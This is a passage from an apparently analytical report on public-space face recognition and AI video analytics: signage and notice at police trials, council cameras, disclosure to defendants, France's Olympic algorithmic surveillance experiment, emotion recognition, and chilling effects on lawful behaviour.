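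Officers handed out leaflets at all six trials. These gave the time and place but were less clear about the purpose, whom the police were looking for and where to find out more. The leaflet for Stratford in 2018 contained less information than the one for the Notting Hill Carnival the year before. The Met restored some of the detail for Soho in December, then went back to the shorter version in Romford. It printed 1,400 leaflets for the second Stratford trial. In Peterborough, where police scanned about 28,000 faces per operation, that many would have been enough for at most one face in 20.

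The Met appears to have created its web page about the trials in July 2018, after five of the ten had taken place, so people who looked online before then would have found little. The force later issued press releases, usually several days before a trial, and Fussey and Murray thought it did so in good faith. A representative of the campaign group Liberty told them that press releases weren't informing the public.

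Better signs would not have given everybody a choice. In Stratford, pedestrians had to walk an extra 18 minutes or pay to go through the Underground ticket barriers to avoid the cameras. In Romford they only had to cross the street, but nothing showed them where the cameras' view ended. A commuter who understood the Stratford sign but walked on because she had a train to catch had not consented.

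Fussey and Murray's study is good evidence that people had little chance to learn about the scanning, but they did not survey pedestrians, so it doesn't measure how many did learn. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch told them that she could count on one hand the people she had met at the trials who seemed really informed. She has probably talked to more passers-by than anyone, but she campaigns against the technology, and people who stop to talk to campaigners may not be typical.

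The signs seem to have changed little since. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) shows temporary street signs at a Met operation in May 2026. A force could test its signs cheaply by having interviewers stop every fiftieth person just beyond the cameras and ask whether they had seen a sign, who was scanning them and what happened to their data. With 400 answers, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The force could then compare designs and distances on different days. The interviewers couldn't be police officers, because some people would give officers the answer that seemed safest.

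### What people want to be told

Researchers know more about what people want from a notice than about whether they read one. In *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) followed 123 people in Pittsburgh for ten days in 2019, using experience sampling, which asks people about a situation while they are in it. When an app detected that someone was visiting a place such as a shop, a bar or a gym, it described a plausible use of cameras there, such as recognising known shoplifters or reading customers' reactions to products. It then asked whether this surprised them, whether they would allow it and whether they would want to know about it. The team collected answers on 2,328 scenarios.

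At the start, 96 per cent of participants wanted to know when they came within range of face recognition, and 51 per cent wanted to know every time. After ten days with only about three prompts a day, 44 per cent of those who had wanted notice every time preferred it less often. One participant said that several notifications "would be really annoying", and another had "become desensitized to the practice". A sizeable minority still wanted to know every time, including one who worried that he would otherwise get used to the cameras.

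Whether people wanted to be told was almost unrelated to whether they would refuse. For ordinary security cameras with no analysis, people wanted notice at least on the first visit in about 60 per cent of answers, but would have refused the cameras in only about 30 per cent. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between the two answers was 0.05, where 0 means no relation. An operator therefore can't infer from the small number of people who opt out that the rest don't care about being told, or treat a request for information as an objection.

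The purpose of the cameras affected people's answers more than anything else, including the kind of place. Yet the usual sign announcing camera surveillance doesn't say whether software analyses the pictures or for what purpose. The participants were young and well educated, and they responded to descriptions rather than real cameras, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The finding about purpose is more likely to hold, since it comes from comparing the same people's answers about many different uses.

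Devices that strangers wear make notice harder still. Camera glasses usually have a small light that comes on during recording. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of people who wear such glasses and people who might be filmed by them, neither group thought the light was adequate. Among the bystanders, 41 per cent favoured a notification on their phones. Even if everybody noticed the light, it would show only that the camera was on, not whether software was looking up their faces.

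The public also knows little about the rules. King's College London, working with Liberty, surveyed more than 2,000 British adults in June 2025 and found significant gaps in their awareness of how lightly the law regulates police use of face recognition. In a survey of 3,216 people commissioned by the ICO, 48 per cent thought the current regulation of police use was appropriate and 38 per cent were neutral. The ICO took the neutral responses as a sign of limited awareness. In the same survey, 91 per cent thought all forces should follow the same rules, but only 42 per cent believed they did. Police can less easily rely on public support as a result, because some people who approve of the regulation may think it includes rules that don't exist.

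### Cameras that residents hadn't heard about

Council cameras hang on lampposts that residents have walked past for years, so they are harder to notice than police face recognition vans, which come with signs and officers. In August 2026, Liberty Investigates published records, obtained under freedom of information law, showing that Preston had face recognition enabled on 130 cameras and North Tyneside on 193. Neither council had consulted the public.

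North Tyneside Council announced its new cameras in March, in a press release about investigations into anti-social behaviour. Helen Bell, a Green councillor there, said the council had talked about cost and safety but had not been clear about "the exact nature of these surveillance cameras". An internal document listed further uses, including to "track suspicious persons and activity" and to search for vulnerable people. The council checks faces on all 193 cameras against watchlists, and adds people to those lists at the request of Northumbria Police. Many of the cameras are in housing blocks, so some tenants can't go home without passing one.

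Preston said that it had only one watchlist, on an internal camera used to look for people banned from the town hall. It later confirmed that this camera was in its One Stop Shop, where residents go for help with welfare and benefits. That leaves 129 cameras with face recognition enabled and no watchlist. Some products let operators search recordings from such cameras for a face, but residents can't tell from the council's answer whether Preston does this. Lancashire Police can also view the live feeds during an investigation.

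Asking a council directly doesn't always establish whether it uses face recognition. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire had told the website Comparitech that they were using it, but told Liberty Investigates that they weren't. They may have stopped, or the people who answered may have understood the term differently, which is easy to do when a camera has the function but nobody has switched it on.

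Peters (2026) reported in *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* that by September councils across England were asking for more regulation as their use of face recognition grew. Earlier in the year, members of a Local Government Association committee had proposed guidance that would encourage councillors to consult communities about surveillance.

A duty to report doesn't help if nobody applies it to systems that police borrow. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance required police to report their use of face recognition to the city council, but the Washington Post (2025) revealed that officers had been secretly using a network of face-recognition cameras. The cameras belonged to a private charity, Project NOLA, and sent alerts to officers' phones. In North Tyneside, too, one body runs the cameras and another supplies the names. The ICO wants the planned British law to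 be clear about police use of data from systems they neither own nor operate.

### The person stopped and the person charged

When officers stop someone after an alert, that person has to deal with any mistake on the spot. In the six trials that Fussey and Murray watched, officers checked the identity of 22 people after alerts, and 14 of them were the wrong person. Current software is far more accurate, but anyone it misidentifies is in the same position. If the officers who stopped Shaun Thompson had told him at once that the software had matched him with his brother's photograph, he could have explained the resemblance. But showing such a picture to the wrong person reveals that somebody else is wanted.

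Officers may also use a phone to scan a person they have already stopped. In Romford, an officer photographed the man who had covered his face, compared the picture with the watchlist and found no match. One of the researchers watched the footage and found that the officer mentioned taking a picture but had no meaningful conversation with the man about it.

Deletion can make it harder to complain later. Cambridgeshire Police delete images linked to an alert within 24 hours, as McMillan reports, so a person who decides two days later that officers treated her unfairly can no longer ask to see the pictures they relied on. The law requires police to log how users handle personal data in automated systems, but those logs don't preserve the images. People stopped and searched by British police can ask for a written record for up to three months afterwards. A similar record after a face match could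 give the time, the score, the threshold and a reference number, and the police could offer to keep the two images if the person wanted to complain.

People charged with a crime may never learn that police used face recognition in their case. In 2024, The Washington Post requested records from more than 100 American police departments that had publicly acknowledged using the technology, and only 30 provided arrest records from such cases. The findings covered more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states over four years and showed that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. Some officers wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or credited a witness, according to extracts in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation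 Finds*. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, instructs officers to leave face recognition out of written reports.

Some departments told the Post that they see no duty to disclose a match, any more than they would disclose every anonymous tip, because they use it only as a lead and never arrest anyone on that basis alone. That argument is fair only if the lead doesn't affect the later evidence, and it often does. An officer puts the best match in a photo line-up, next to people who look less like the suspect, and a witness who saw the crime for a few seconds picks the closest face. Police then record that the witness identified the defendant. A defence lawyer who doesn't know about the search will question the witness's eyesight or honesty, when the real weakness is that the software chose a lookalike for the line-up. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests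 to line-ups tainted in this way.

People who know that police used a face match to identify them can challenge their arrest in court, as a recent Kentucky case shows. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective, alleging that the arrest was based solely on a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case in November 2026. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", but he has not yet decided whether the detective relied on the match alone. Osorio could make this argument only because he knew about the match, so the rule offers little protection where police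 hide their searches.

Courts and lawmakers have started to require disclosure. In 2023 a New Jersey appeal court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, whom police had identified through a face search after a robbery, was entitled to information about the software, its error rates and the other candidates it had returned. Washington state and Maryland have laws that require disclosure to defendants, but most American states had no such rule when the Post investigated. In England, prosecutors must disclose material that might undermine their case or help the defence. They decide what meets that test, and a prosecutor who is sure the match was correct may not think information about the face search does.

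### Registers, reports and assessments

No sign could hold everything these groups need, so the usual remedy is to publish information in layers. European data protection regulators recommend a short sign that gives the most important facts and directs people to a fuller notice elsewhere. This suits the woman with seven seconds if the sign itself gives the purpose and the operator's name. The fuller notice reaches far fewer people. The Met put an email address for questions on its leaflets, but the force told Fussey and Murray that hardly anyone used it. Fussey and Murray suggested adding a web address or a QR code.

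A public register would list every face recognition system in an area, with its operator, location, purpose, watchlist, retention period and any police access. Amsterdam has required operators to report cameras and other sensors in public places since 2021 and shows them on an online map. With a register like this, residents of Preston and North Tyneside could have found out about the cameras without a freedom of information request. Few pedestrians would check it, but journalists, councillors and tenants' groups would use it more and could raise objections before a council extended its system. The register would need a penalty for leaving a system out and precise definitions, including whether a camera counts if its face recognition is switched off.

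Reports on individual operations help people judge whether the scanning is worthwhile. Police forces including the Met and Greater Manchester already publish figures for each one. A yearly total is less useful because it can hide differences between operations. Suppose a force scans 20,000 faces at a station and makes 12 arrests, then scans 60,000 in a shopping street and makes none. The combined rate is about one arrest per 6,700 faces, which sounds respectable even though the second operation led to no arrests.

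Even a report on one operation can mislead if it includes arrests that the cameras didn't prompt. Police arrested eight people during the January 2019 trial in Romford, but only two after an alert from the van's cameras. Two others were shoplifting suspects whom security guards had caught nearby, and four were people who had avoided the cameras. The trial ended early that day because so many officers were busy with those last four arrests. A useful report would separate arrests that followed alerts from all others and state how many people officers stopped for avoiding the cameras. It would also give the threshold, the size and categories of the watchlist, the hours, the alerts that officers never resolved, and what happened later in court.

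Publishing figures doesn't end criticism of police face recognition. Big Brother Watch (2025) used a figure from the Met's 2025 report to object that the force had scanned more than three million people in a year, and to warn that the technology "risks making London feel like an open prison". The Green politician Zoë Garbett still described the force's use of the technology as lacking transparency, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). Both reactions are reasonable. The Met tells the public more than most forces do, but a person in a London street may not know that the report exists.

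Impact assessments are most useful to overseers, because they set out the risks the operator considered before it started. The Met published the assessments for its trials although the law didn't require it to, so Fussey and Murray could point out that they barely considered people who weren't on the watchlist. Outsiders who read Cambridgeshire's assessment could also spot its mistake of claiming that the software shows no bias without stating the threshold. But publication is a poor substitute for an overseer with the power to act. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* reports on a study that found a lack of rigorous oversight in British and European trials of live recognition. An overseer also needs documents that a force may have good reason to withhold from everyone else, such as the intelligence behind a choice of location.

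### The case against telling people more

Police officers sometimes complain that publicity warns off the people they are looking for. During the second Stratford trial, some blamed leaflets and social media for the low number of matches. One said that by the afternoon "everyone in the neighbourhood knew about the trial". Nobody measured whether publicity was the cause. Two of the six trials, both in Soho, had another obvious disadvantage because they ran by day, although the violence they targeted peaked late at night.

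Signs could put off some wanted people, but they have not stopped the technology from working. The Met uses signs, and according to Reuters it credits live recognition with about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024. Suppose that clearer signs in Peterborough had led one in five wanted people to turn back. Police would then have had about seven confirmed matches instead of nine, but they would have given proper notice to people whose faces they scanned more than 56,000 times. Some might think that was not worth it if one of the two who got away was violent.

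Publicity can also help the police. Officers at Stratford claimed that the cameras deterred and disrupted crime as well as catching suspects, and cameras deter only people who know about them. In Romford, an officer noticed a man hiding his face as he passed and used a handheld device to match him to someone wanted for a serious offence. Dropping the signs would also raise a legal problem. British law treats surveillance as covert if police carry it out in a way calculated to keep people unaware of it, and covert surveillance needs separate authorisation. Reports published after an operation do little to help wanted people avoid the cameras, because they describe where the van has already been.

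Another objection is that notices wear people out. The Pittsburgh participants began to tire of prompts at about three a day. A North Tyneside resident who passed a dozen cameras daily, and got a phone alert for each, would receive more than 4,000 a year. Zhang and colleagues suggest software they call a privacy assistant, which would learn what each person cares about and alert them only to that. Someone might ask to hear about police watchlists but not about cameras that count customers. The assistant would need operators to broadcast, in a standard form, what their cameras do, and they have little reason to do so unless the law requires it. It would also need its user's location, so a badly designed one could create a new record of the user's movements. People without a smartphone would still depend on signs.

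Sign fatigue, where people see so many signs that they stop reading them, is a better reason to install fewer cameras or write better signs than to put up no signs. A resident who ignores twelve signs in a day can still choose to read the next one, perhaps because it is outside a clinic, but only if the council has put it up.

Telling people may also change how they behave. Someone who reads that police are scanning faces near a mosque or a demonstration may stay away, even though she has done nothing wrong. But if nobody told her, the police would scan her in circumstances she would have avoided. If lawful visitors would stay away once they knew, the police have a reason to move the cameras. Signs that exaggerate are harder to defend. A permanent sign stating that face recognition "may be in use", beside a camera that runs for four hours a week, also discourages people during the other 164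 hours. An electronic sign that lights up only while the software is running would avoid this, as long as the operator connects the two so that neither can work without the other.

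## AI analysis that does not name anyone

A sign announcing face recognition doesn't cover software that analyses people without identifying them. Some of this software infers a trait, mood or behaviour from a person's image, which is called characterisation. Other software tracks an unnamed person from camera to camera. Operators often present both as less intrusive than face recognition, and for some uses they are right.

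### How the analysis works

Software counts a crowd by finding each head in the picture. Where people stand too close together to separate, it estimates the number per square metre, and the operator can set an alert for when the density passes a certain level. It spots loitering by drawing a box around each figure and starting a timer when the box enters a marked zone. Fight detection often reduces each body to a stick figure and compares its movements with examples of punches, kicks and falls. Police in the German city of Mannheim began testing video analysis in late 2018, and Hamburg's police started using it in one district in July 2023.

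Age and sex estimation software uses a neural network trained on labelled faces to give a new face the most likely label. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial products got the sex wrong for up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Emotion software works the same way, with labels such as "angry" or "happy". It therefore learns which emotion the labellers saw in a face, which may not be what the person felt.

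Gait recognition compares how people walk. Software cuts the person's outline out of each frame, turns the outlines from several steps into a list of numbers and compares the lists, much as it compares face templates. It can work from behind, though a long coat or a heavy bag changes the outline. Clothing search software labels the figures in a recording, so an officer can search for everyone in a red jacket between two and three o'clock. Re-identification turns the look of the whole body into a list of numbers and searches for a similar list on the next camera. Duke's campus footage became a standard test for this task. The method relies heavily on clothes, so it often fails once the person changes them.

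The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains that the police use such programs both live, to alert a control room, and afterwards, to search recordings.

### Personal data and biometric data

Under the GDPR, information is personal if someone could identify the person it concerns by reasonable means, even if that takes records another organisation holds. Biometric data is a narrower category that must come from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm their unique identification. A gait template that can pick out one walker qualifies, but a guess that somebody is angry usually doesn't, because many people are angry. The law may therefore protect information about a person's mood less strictly than their face template. Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner likewise lists gait with fingerprints and DNA,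 and puts emotions and behaviour in a separate "inferential" group (Webster, 2026, *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*).

Suppose a city's software gives the number 4127 to a woman who leaves a block of flats at eight in the morning, then follows her past a clinic, an office and a bar until she returns at seven in the evening. An officer then identifies her, perhaps by matching the time she passed a ticket barrier with her travel card record. Her name now applies to the whole day's record, including the clinic. That record was personal data from the morning on, even though nobody knew her name until the evening, because anyone with access to the right records could have named her. Most such records are not hard to trace. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were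 enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

Adding the name last can also attribute a stranger's movements, such as the visit to the clinic, to the person named. If the software links one camera to the next correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the day includes 40 such links, the chance that the whole record follows one woman is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy, it is about 67 per cent.

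It is less clear whether the record is biometric. A coat isn't a characteristic of the body, and Gikay points out that clothing doesn't uniquely identify anyone, since several people can own the same jacket. But if the software could use the woman's build and walk to find her again the next day in a different coat, it would serve the same purpose as a face template.

Tracking people's cars raises the same problem. The American company Flock Safety has a network of 120,000 cameras that read number plates and track vehicles, according to Chatellier (2026), in *Flock, l'entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis*. One of its founders had the idea after repeated car break-ins near his home, when the police said they could do nothing without plate numbers. Local agencies buy the cameras, but the cameras are connected and work as a national system. In May 2025, 404 Media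 reported, an officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 of them for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety, but whatever the motive, the officer was using car tracking to find a person.

Some people-counting systems store only totals. In 2022, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, took the view that software processes personal data whenever people appear in the images, even if it destroys the images almost at once. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official review of France's Olympic cameras, relies on that view. A counter therefore handles personal data for an instant, but the totals it keeps, such as "1,312 people between nine and ten", are not about any particular person. Small totals are an exception. If the counter over a clinic's side door records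 one visitor at three o'clock, someone who saw a neighbour in the street at that time can guess that the neighbour went to the clinic. An operator can prevent this by not storing counts below, say, ten.

The German ruling on number plates doesn't easily apply to a people counter. The court objected that police deliberately checked every driver to find the ones they wanted, whereas a counter compares nobody with a list and can't lead to anyone being stopped. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Public Space, and the Right to Be Ignored*, Pin (2023) argues that the law focuses too narrowly on individuals. Software can record how fast people walk, what they carry and which flags they hold at a protest, and this information is useful to companies and governments even if nobody in the crowd is identifiable. He is right that a daily count of flags could help a government act against a movement, but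 that harm falls on the group, so rules about personal data are a poor way to prevent it.

### The French Olympic scheme

Around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, France tested AI analysis that does not name anyone. A law of May 2023 allowed it only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and only until 31 March 2025. The software could look for eight things: intrusion into a forbidden zone, movement in the wrong direction, dense crowds, sudden crowd movements, unattended objects, firearms, fires, and people who had fallen. The law banned face recognition and all use of biometric data. The software could not link its results to other personal data and could only alert an operator to an event. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, copied these limits for use in shops.

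The Paris police, the Paris transport operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the town of Cannes took part. The Comité d'évaluation collected their figures:

| Operator and events | What the software looked for | Alerts | False | Useful to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Unattended objects | 193 | 151 | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Dense crowds | 346 | 41 | 1 |
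| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | Not given |
| SNCF, six events | Unattended objects | 629 | 423 | Not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowds, wrong direction, fires | 431 | 45 | 55 |

Only 14 of RATP's 2,085 alerts were useful, or about one in 150. Many of the others were correct but pointless because maintenance workers in tunnels had triggered them. Benches and puddles set off false alerts, and, more seriously, the software mistook homeless people sitting still for abandoned luggage. At the Cannes film festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms, roughly two a minute, with one officer on duty at a time. None of the 25,639 that officers dealt with required anyone to go to the scene. Results in Cannes had improved by the Christmas market, after staff chose better-placed cameras and raised the alarm threshold.

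Alerts rarely led to arrests. SNCF's security staff reported one person who had entered a closed tunnel, and police arrested another who had been on the tracks at the Gare du Nord. The committee partly attributed this to the huge police presence at the Games, which left the software less to add. There is little evidence of what the software missed, though the committee had wanted staff to test it by abandoning a bag or staging a fire. It judged the benefit limited but real, and found that the scheme as run did not violate civil liberties.

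The Senate concluded in a February 2025 review that the results were too thin to justify either making the scheme permanent or dropping it, but it saw several arguments for extending the experiment. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out Parliament's first attempt at an extension because it had nothing to do with the transport security bill that contained it, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a submission to the Council. The government then put an extension into the bill for the 2030 Winter Games. Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025) tried to delete it with *Amendement N° CL7* but failed, and the scheme was extended until 2027. In May 2026 the Senate received a bill that would bring the analysis into general use, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026).

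A security law known as RIPOST went less far that summer but extended the experiment to 2030. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), police may now also use the software around buildings and public places at particular risk of attack, even when there is no event. Each permit lasts up to three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat lasts. La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the scheme, calls this a strategy of small steps. The description fits, because Parliament first approved the experiment for less than two years and it may still be running seven years after it began, though the evaluation gave little reason to widen it.

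### Whether a face shows an emotion

The French law excluded emotion analysis, for which the evidence is weak. In a 2019 review of more than a thousand studies, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but on average less than 30 per cent of the time, and that people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

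Suppose 20 of 1,000 people on a station platform are angry. If 30 per cent of them scowl, and 5 per cent of the others scowl because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes, only six of the 55 people scowling are angry. Software that detected every scowl perfectly and treated it as anger would be wrong about the other 49, or nearly nine in ten. Better cameras wouldn't help, because the error comes from inferring a feeling from a facial expression.

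Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries, and reported in 2021 that certain expressions tend to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sports events. That supports a link, on average, between facial expressions and situations, but the team didn't know what the people in the videos felt. Gikay, who generally favours police use of new technology, accepts that emotion software struggles with cultural differences and context, and that nobody has a reliable way to validate it, but he would still regulate it rather than ban it. European law bans it in workplaces and schools, with exceptions, but not in the street. Webster would permit only technologies with a solid scientific basis, which emotion recognition currently lacks.

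### Consent, reuse and notice

A passer-by has little reason to insist on giving consent before software counts her, since the count keeps nothing about her and can't affect how anyone treats her. She has more reason to object to software that infers a mood she may be trying to hide. Yet the explicit consent rule covers biometric data that identifies people, so an operator might be able to infer moods on a weaker legal basis than it would need to match faces. Analysis that doesn't name anyone is also harder to refuse than face recognition. A scarf over the face may defeat face recognition, but not software that tracks people by their coats and builds, and someone who turns back or waits for the cameras to stop may trigger an alert for walking the wrong way or loitering. In France, the decree on the Olympic scheme removed the right to object.

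Reuse is a smaller problem when only totals are kept, because a council can share its hourly counts with a planner without exposing anyone. Alerts carry more risk because the footage behind them is kept, for up to 30 days in the case of the Paris police. The French committee allowed some incidental uses. If a camera that guards a train depot against terrorism reports an intruder who turns out to be spraying graffiti, staff may act on it. They may not install the camera there to catch graffiti artists, or use it to check when employees take breaks. The rule is sensible, but enforcing it means proving why an operator chose a location, and the operator can nearly always cite terrorism as the reason.

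Notices about this kind of analysis have to explain more than notices about face recognition, which most people have at least heard of. The French posters listed what the software looked for, but many were only A4 or A3, and committee members saw that people missed them. The official phrase, "augmented" video protection, meant little to the public. During the Olympics, 32 people visited SNCF's web page about the scheme. In a survey of 1,005 adults that December, 61 per cent had heard of the experiment, but only one in five said they knew exactly what it was.

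Anonymity also makes it harder for people to find out what an operator holds about them. To get her footage from a system that had never named her, a passenger had to identify herself to SNCF with details such as the time, the place, her clothes and a photograph. An employee then looked for her by hand. Of 11 people who made requests, three got their images.

### Functions that an operator can switch on later

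A camera that counts people can often be made to follow them by changing a software setting, as with the face recognition in council cameras. French police used BriefCam, software for searching recordings that included face recognition. The CNIL found that officers did not generally use that function, but learned of one criminal investigation in which they had. In December 2024 it ordered the interior ministry and six local authorities to correct breaches in their use of the software.

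Transport for London tested AI behaviour detection at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. It blurred people's faces at first, but about six months in it began to unblur those of suspected fare dodgers, according to documents that WIRED obtained. WIRED also reported in 2024 that Network Rail, which runs Britain's largest stations, had used Amazon's software in trials to estimate passengers' age and sex and possibly their emotions. A supplier said it had dropped this feature during the trials.

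If a council puts up a sign reading "These cameras count pedestrians" and an administrator turns on clothing search the next day, the sign becomes false even though the camera is the same. A sign listing everything the camera could do would stay true, but it would alarm people about functions that may never run. It would be better for the sign to name the functions in use, and for the law to make operators replace it before they change the setting. Cannes had to do something like this, because its large metal signs carried the dates of each trial and had to be replaced when the dates changed. Officials there disliked the cost, and for the second round they fitted all the dates on one sign, which forced the town council to settle them in advance.

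### The case for leaving names out

Operators argue that they have too many cameras for staff to watch. SNCF has about 70,000 and only a few dozen people to watch them, so nobody sees most of the footage. Software that reports a crush at a station entrance lets staff respond without watching or identifying everyone else. Gikay describes shop software that detects gestures associated with shoplifting and automatically blurs faces, which a shop could use instead of scanning every customer against a watchlist. France's highest administrative court and the CNIL have found such software illegal, but La Quadrature du Net complains that many shops still use it.

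Critics doubt that leaving out the name protects people as much as operators claim. The French government's impact study stated that doing without face recognition would preserve anonymity, but an article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire disputes this. Once an alert flags someone, an operator can follow her by eye from camera to camera, and a guard can make her leave without knowing her name. The CNCDH, France's human rights commission, warned in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) that people tend to go along with a computer's alerts, so staff may follow them without checking. People who sit on the ground or stay in one place for hours are the most likely to set off alerts, and many of them are poor. The Defender of Rights, an independent French official, worried that operators could use the software to find groups standing around in working-class districts, though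 she accepted that a short list of permitted uses reduced that risk.

The public doesn't seem to care much whether cameras identify people, either. In the committee's survey, 81 per cent favoured AI cameras that spot dangerous situations without recognising anyone, and 76 per cent favoured cameras that recognise particular people. The small gap could mean that people are comfortable with both or, since so few understood the experiment, that they saw little difference between them.

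The operators' argument is convincing for counting people and measuring crowd density, where staff need to know only how many people there are. It is much weaker for tracking, since a record of one person's day reveals nearly as much when it is labelled with a number instead of a name. Even for counting, the strength of the argument depends on the equipment the operator buys. An infrared beam across a doorway can count visitors but can never recognise them, so counting alone does not justify a council's choice of a camera with face recognition.

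## Changes in behaviour among people who expect to be scanned

A pedestrian who passes a council camera can't tell whether it counts heads or recognises faces, and she may act as though it recognises hers. If she skips a rally for that reason, the camera has changed what she does even if nobody ever switched face recognition on. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful conduct because they expect someone to watch them. The claim has three steps:

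1. People learn, or come to believe, that software scans faces in a certain place.
2. They expect the scan to cost them something, such as a police visit, a lost job or a record that someone uses against them later.
3. They therefore drop or alter something lawful, such as protesting, worshipping or meeting a friend.

Interviewers can test the first step by asking people in the street what they have noticed. They can test the second by asking what people fear and comparing the answers with what the police have done. The third is the hardest to test because it requires counts of what people did and a comparison that separates the effect of the cameras from the effects of the weather, the cause and the number of officers present.

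A real effect may not show up in attendance figures. Suppose 40 per cent of a mosque's regular worshippers know about a camera, 30 per cent of those expect trouble from it, and 20 per cent of those stay away. Attendance would fall by 2.4 per cent, or 12 people in a congregation of 500. If attendance normally varies by about 10 per cent from week to week, a researcher would need about 140 weeks of figures from before the camera and 140 from after it for the drop to reach twice its standard error. Fourteen similar mosques could supply the same amount of data in ten weeks before and ten weeks after. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for live recognition in Britain, so the lack of a recorded fall in attendance is weak evidence that nobody stayed away.

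### What people say they would do

The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners for its 2019 report on live face recognition. Of those aged 16 to 24, 38 per cent said they would stay away from events where the police were using it. If about 150 of the respondents were in that age group, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

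People who say they would avoid places with face recognition may not do so. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions, and found that behaviour changed only about half as much. A teenager can tell an interviewer that she would avoid a scanned concert without having to give up a ticket. Interviews can also understate avoidance, since the people who fear surveillance most may refuse to take part.

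Asking people what they have done avoids some of the uncertainty of asking what they would do. In 2013 the PEN American Center, a writers' organisation, asked 520 American writers how they had responded to news of government surveillance, and 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. Writers who cared about surveillance were probably more likely to answer.

Researchers who study protest have a better method. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) asked people whether they intended to join a climate rally on 20 September 2019, and afterwards asked whether they had gone. A study of a 2016 march in Hong Kong, described in *Choosing The Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (2022), recorded the plans of 1,741 students a week ahead. Neither study was about cameras, but the design would suit research on face scanning. If police announced that they would scan a march,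 researchers could remind a random half of their study participants of this beforehand, then compare how many in each half went.

### What people under surveillance describe

*Mapping Muslims* (2013), a report by lawyers and civil rights groups, draws on interviews with 57 American Muslims about police surveillance in and around New York. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a Brooklyn imam said that people tell him they will pray at home and "mention the [NYPD] camera right outside the mosque as the reason".

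The imam's remark covers all three steps, since the worshippers knew about the camera, disliked what it implied and stopped coming. But he was repeating what others had told him, and some of them may have used the camera as an excuse. The interviews also took place after journalists had exposed a police programme that sent informers into mosques, so the camera was one part of what people feared. Unlike attendance figures, interviews like these can explain why a person stays away, but they can't establish how many people do.

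Some people respond to face recognition in ways that a head count would miss. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests* describes students at campus protests wearing keffiyehs and face masks to hide from cameras. These students still came, but they had to take a precaution that may itself attract the police, as it did in Romford. Stahl makes the related point that people may take burdensome precautions even if nobody ever abuses the surveillance.

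### Experiments and records of real conduct

A randomised experiment can show whether expecting surveillance causes people to change their behaviour. Karpa (2026) reports one from Kazakhstan in November 2023, with 5,025 participants. Before answering sensitive and harmless questions, some participants read a reminder of government surveillance, some read an assurance of privacy, and the rest read neither. The reminder reduced responses to the sensitive questions by about three percentage points, and the assurance had no effect.

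The three-point change is small, but it concerns only skipping a survey question, and going to a rally exposes people to much more. The failure of the assurance is a problem for police forces that rely on promises of deletion. The assurance may have failed because people didn't believe it, which would be unsurprising in an authoritarian state, or because the comparison group wasn't worried to begin with.

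Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran an experiment on online data collection with a representative sample, followed by focus groups, and found that people censored themselves. Women, older people and the less educated felt less comfortable overall, but the researchers found no evidence that surveillance deterred them more than others, so discomfort reported in a survey may not lead to changed behaviour. *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, by Karpa, describes a 2022 experiment that asked whether people supported a system that used face recognition and other records to identify offenders. Some participants were told that offenders could include people at an unauthorised protest. Their answers do not show whether they would avoid a protest because of such a system.

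Records of what people do avoid relying on their own accounts, but it is harder to tell what caused a change. The legal scholar Jon Penney studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely American agencies monitored the internet. Visits immediately fell sharply. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, and the study did not rely on self-reports, so this is strong evidence that people who learn of surveillance can change what they do, at least at home and online.

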